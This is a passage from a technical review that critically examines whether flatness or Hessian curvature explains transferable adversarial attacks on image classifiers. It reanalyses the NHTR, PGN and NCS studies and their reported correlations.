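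According to the README in Ecosyste.ms' *TransferAttackSurrogates*, an index page for the study's code, Zhang and colleagues reported the absolute value of the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude. An absolute value can hide whether the loss curves upwards or downwards, but that matters less here because the input Hessian of a rectifier network such as ResNet-18 has no negative eigenvalues.

### How a rectifier network can seem to have a negative trace

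*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) claims that the input Hessian has a negative trace near the local maxima where adversarial examples end up, which seems to contradict that last point. Minimising the trace would therefore make the maxima sharper, so the paper's attack, NHTR, penalises negative traces instead.

At a maximum inside the norm ball, the Hessian of a smooth function has a trace of zero or less. This need not hold for adversarial examples at the edge of the ball, where the loss may still be rising outwards and can curve either way. In a rectifier network, the trace cannot be negative.

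Yet the paper reports negative traces on Inception v3, which is a rectifier network. Their average size was 12.5 for examples made with RAP, 9.3 for PGN and 5.2 for NHTR. The explanation probably lies in the estimator, which compares the loss at three points a distance apart instead of taking second derivatives at one:

$$\frac{L(x + hv) + L(x - hv) - 2L(x)}{h^2}$$

In the earlier example of a sharp peak, $5 - 10|a|$, the second derivative is zero on either side of the peak. But at the peak, the estimator gives $(4 + 4 - 10)/0.01 = -200$ with $h = 0.1$ and $-2{,}000$ with $h = 0.01$. The estimate keeps growing in magnitude as $h$ shrinks because the second derivative does not exist there.

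Averaging the loss over nearby images can also produce negative curvature. In this example, averaging over all points within 0.1 of each image gives $4.5 - 50a^2$ near the peak. This is a rounded peak with a second derivative of $-100$, even though the original loss has no negative second derivative anywhere. An attack that averages gradients over random neighbours climbs a smoothed surface of this kind, so the rounded-peak picture can still be useful for rectifier networks. But it describes the averaged loss, not the Hessian of the original loss at an individual image.

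The reported numbers may therefore indicate something about how quickly the loss falls around an adversarial example, but they are not Hessian traces. They also measure only one direction, because the paper replaces Hutchinson's random directions with the direction of the gradient. If the curvature were $-10$ along the gradient and 20 along another direction, the estimator would return a negative value even though the two add up to 10.

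#### What the attack does in practice

NHTR's final objective is simpler than its derivation. With the published settings, it maximises a weighted average of the loss at three points:

$$0.3\,L(x') + 0.35\,L(x' + hv) + 0.35\,L(x' - hv)$$

Here $x'$ is a random neighbour of the adversarial image, and $v$ points along the gradient, so NHTR is close to PGN with an uphill point added. The objective can be written as $L(x')$ plus $0.35h^2$ times the estimated curvature, so it favours blunter peaks. But the curvature term keeps increasing as the curvature rises above zero, so the objective does not specifically favour zero curvature.

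The printed algorithm also has the same scaling problem as PGN's, which would make all three points nearly identical. The code presumably uses a different scaling, but the size of $h$ matters a great deal because the estimator depends on crossing kinks in the loss.

NHTR transferred better than PGN in all four single-surrogate settings. With an Inception v3 surrogate, NHTR's average success rate over five targets was 69.7%, compared with 64.1% for PGN. The rates were 78.8% and 69.3% with a ResNet-101 surrogate, and 67.8% and 62.9% with a ViT.

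NHTR computes three gradients for each random neighbour, while PGN computes two, and NHTR took 33.3 seconds to attack ten images compared with PGN's 21.1. Giving PGN 30 neighbours per round instead of 20 would match the number of gradients and help show whether the curvature term is responsible for NHTR's gains. The three attacks rank in the same order by estimated flatness and by transfer, but three are too few to establish a relationship.

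### Correlations across nine attacks

Qiu and colleagues compared more attacks but did not measure the Hessian. They ran nine attacks on a ResNet-50 and an Inception v3, using 100 images, and tested the adversarial examples on other networks. They sampled 100 points around each example and calculated the standard deviation of the loss and its average slope, which is the change in loss divided by the distance from the example.

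They summarised the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on how the attacks rank on each measure. A value of $-1$ means that the flattest attack transfers best, the second flattest second best, and so on.

| Surrogate | Measure | Reported correlation | Recalculated from the printed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard deviation | −0.92 | −0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | Slope | −0.90 | −0.90 |
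| Inception v3 | Standard deviation | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| Inception v3 | Slope | −0.87 | −0.87 |

Each correlation is based on nine points, one for each attack's average. The correlation reported as perfect is not quite perfect in the printed data, because on Inception v3 the PI attack had a lower standard deviation than VMI and VNI but transferred worse than both.

The correlations are still strong, but attacks with similar flatness can have very different success rates. On the ResNet-50, RAP and NCS had almost the same slope (0.0647 and 0.0634) but succeeded 79.63% and 94.00% of the time. The standard deviations vary by less than 4% across all nine attacks. One reason may be that Qiu and colleagues sampled points up to 0.5 from the adversarial image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is eight times the attack's budget, and the sampled points are mostly noise.

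Differences in computation may explain part of the pattern. The three weakest attacks used 10 gradients each, while the other six used between 200 and 3,100. Leaving out those three weakens the two slope correlations to −0.83 on the ResNet-50 and −0.77 on Inception v3. The correlation for the standard deviation weakens to −0.60 on the ResNet-50 but strengthens to −1 on Inception v3. With only six points each, these figures can change a lot if two attacks swap ranks.

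The attacks are also not independent samples. Several of them average gradients over nearby images, which could both improve transfer and flatten the measured loss. Qiu and colleagues note that every example fooled its own surrogate, but the examples may still have reached different losses.

### Sharpness, accuracy and robustness

The argument that flatness helps transfer attacks is appealing largely because of research on ordinary training, where the evidence is disputed. In *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues describe the relationship between sharpness and accuracy on new data as scientifically controversial, citing Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), among others.

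A surrogate's accuracy on new data does not reliably predict transfer either. Zhang and colleagues found that the data augmentations that produced the most accurate surrogates also led to the worst transfer attacks. So even if flatness predicted accuracy, that would not show that it predicts transfer.

The evidence from adversarial robustness is also mixed. Stutz and colleagues (2021), cited by Gubri and colleagues, found that adversarially trained networks are flatter in weight space than ordinary ones, and Zhang and colleagues found them smoother in input space. But strengthening the surrogate's adversarial training eventually makes transfer worse, so flatness alone does not ensure good transfer.

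Some researchers who promoted flatness now make more limited claims. Ge and colleagues, who introduced PGN, acknowledge that they offer experiments but no theoretical analysis of why flatness should improve transfer. In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, the group behind RAP writes that flatness alone does not guarantee high transferability. They argue that the attacker must also choose surrogates that respond to attacks much as the target does.

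### What else changed in each comparison

The five sets of measurements cover different surfaces and compare different things:

| Study | Surface | What it compares | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | Weights | Three kinds of ResNet-50 | Top eigenvalue, trace, loss rise |
| *Going Further* | Weights | Epochs of ResNet-50 training | Top eigenvalue, trace |
| *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* | Images | Surrogates trained in different ways | Top eigenvalue, gradient similarity |
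| NHTR | Images | Three attacks on Inception v3 | Curvature estimate along the gradient |
| NCS | Images | Nine attacks on each of two networks | Slope, spread of the loss |

None of these measures gives the full Hessian spectrum. The missing detail could matter, because LGV's top eigenvalues account for only 2% to 4% of the trace. We cannot tell from the two numbers whether LGV lowered a few hundred large eigenvalues, shrank the many small ones, or changed the balance between positive and negative curvature. A full spectrum for each surrogate would let us tell, and would also show whether the better surrogates share anything besides a smaller trace.

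More seriously, none of the comparisons isolates flatness. LGV-SWA and the original ResNet-50 are both single networks, so variation between attack steps cannot explain the difference in their transfer rates. But they also differ in accuracy and training, and Gubri and colleagues do not measure gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues measure it and find that it often changes along with smoothness. The NHTR and NCS comparisons keep the surrogate's weights fixed, but the attacks use different amounts of sampling and may reach different losses.

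A better test would compare surrogates that differ in curvature but have equal loss on the adversarial examples and equal gradient similarity to the target. Every attack would also have to use the same number of networks and gradients. None of the five studies does this.

Rescaling a surrogate's layers can greatly increase the top eigenvalue and trace of its weight-space Hessian without changing the adversarial images that I-FGSM produces, so these raw values cannot by themselves determine how well the attack transfers. If flatter surrogates do better in practice, the cause must be some property that usually accompanies low curvature and that rescaling does not change.
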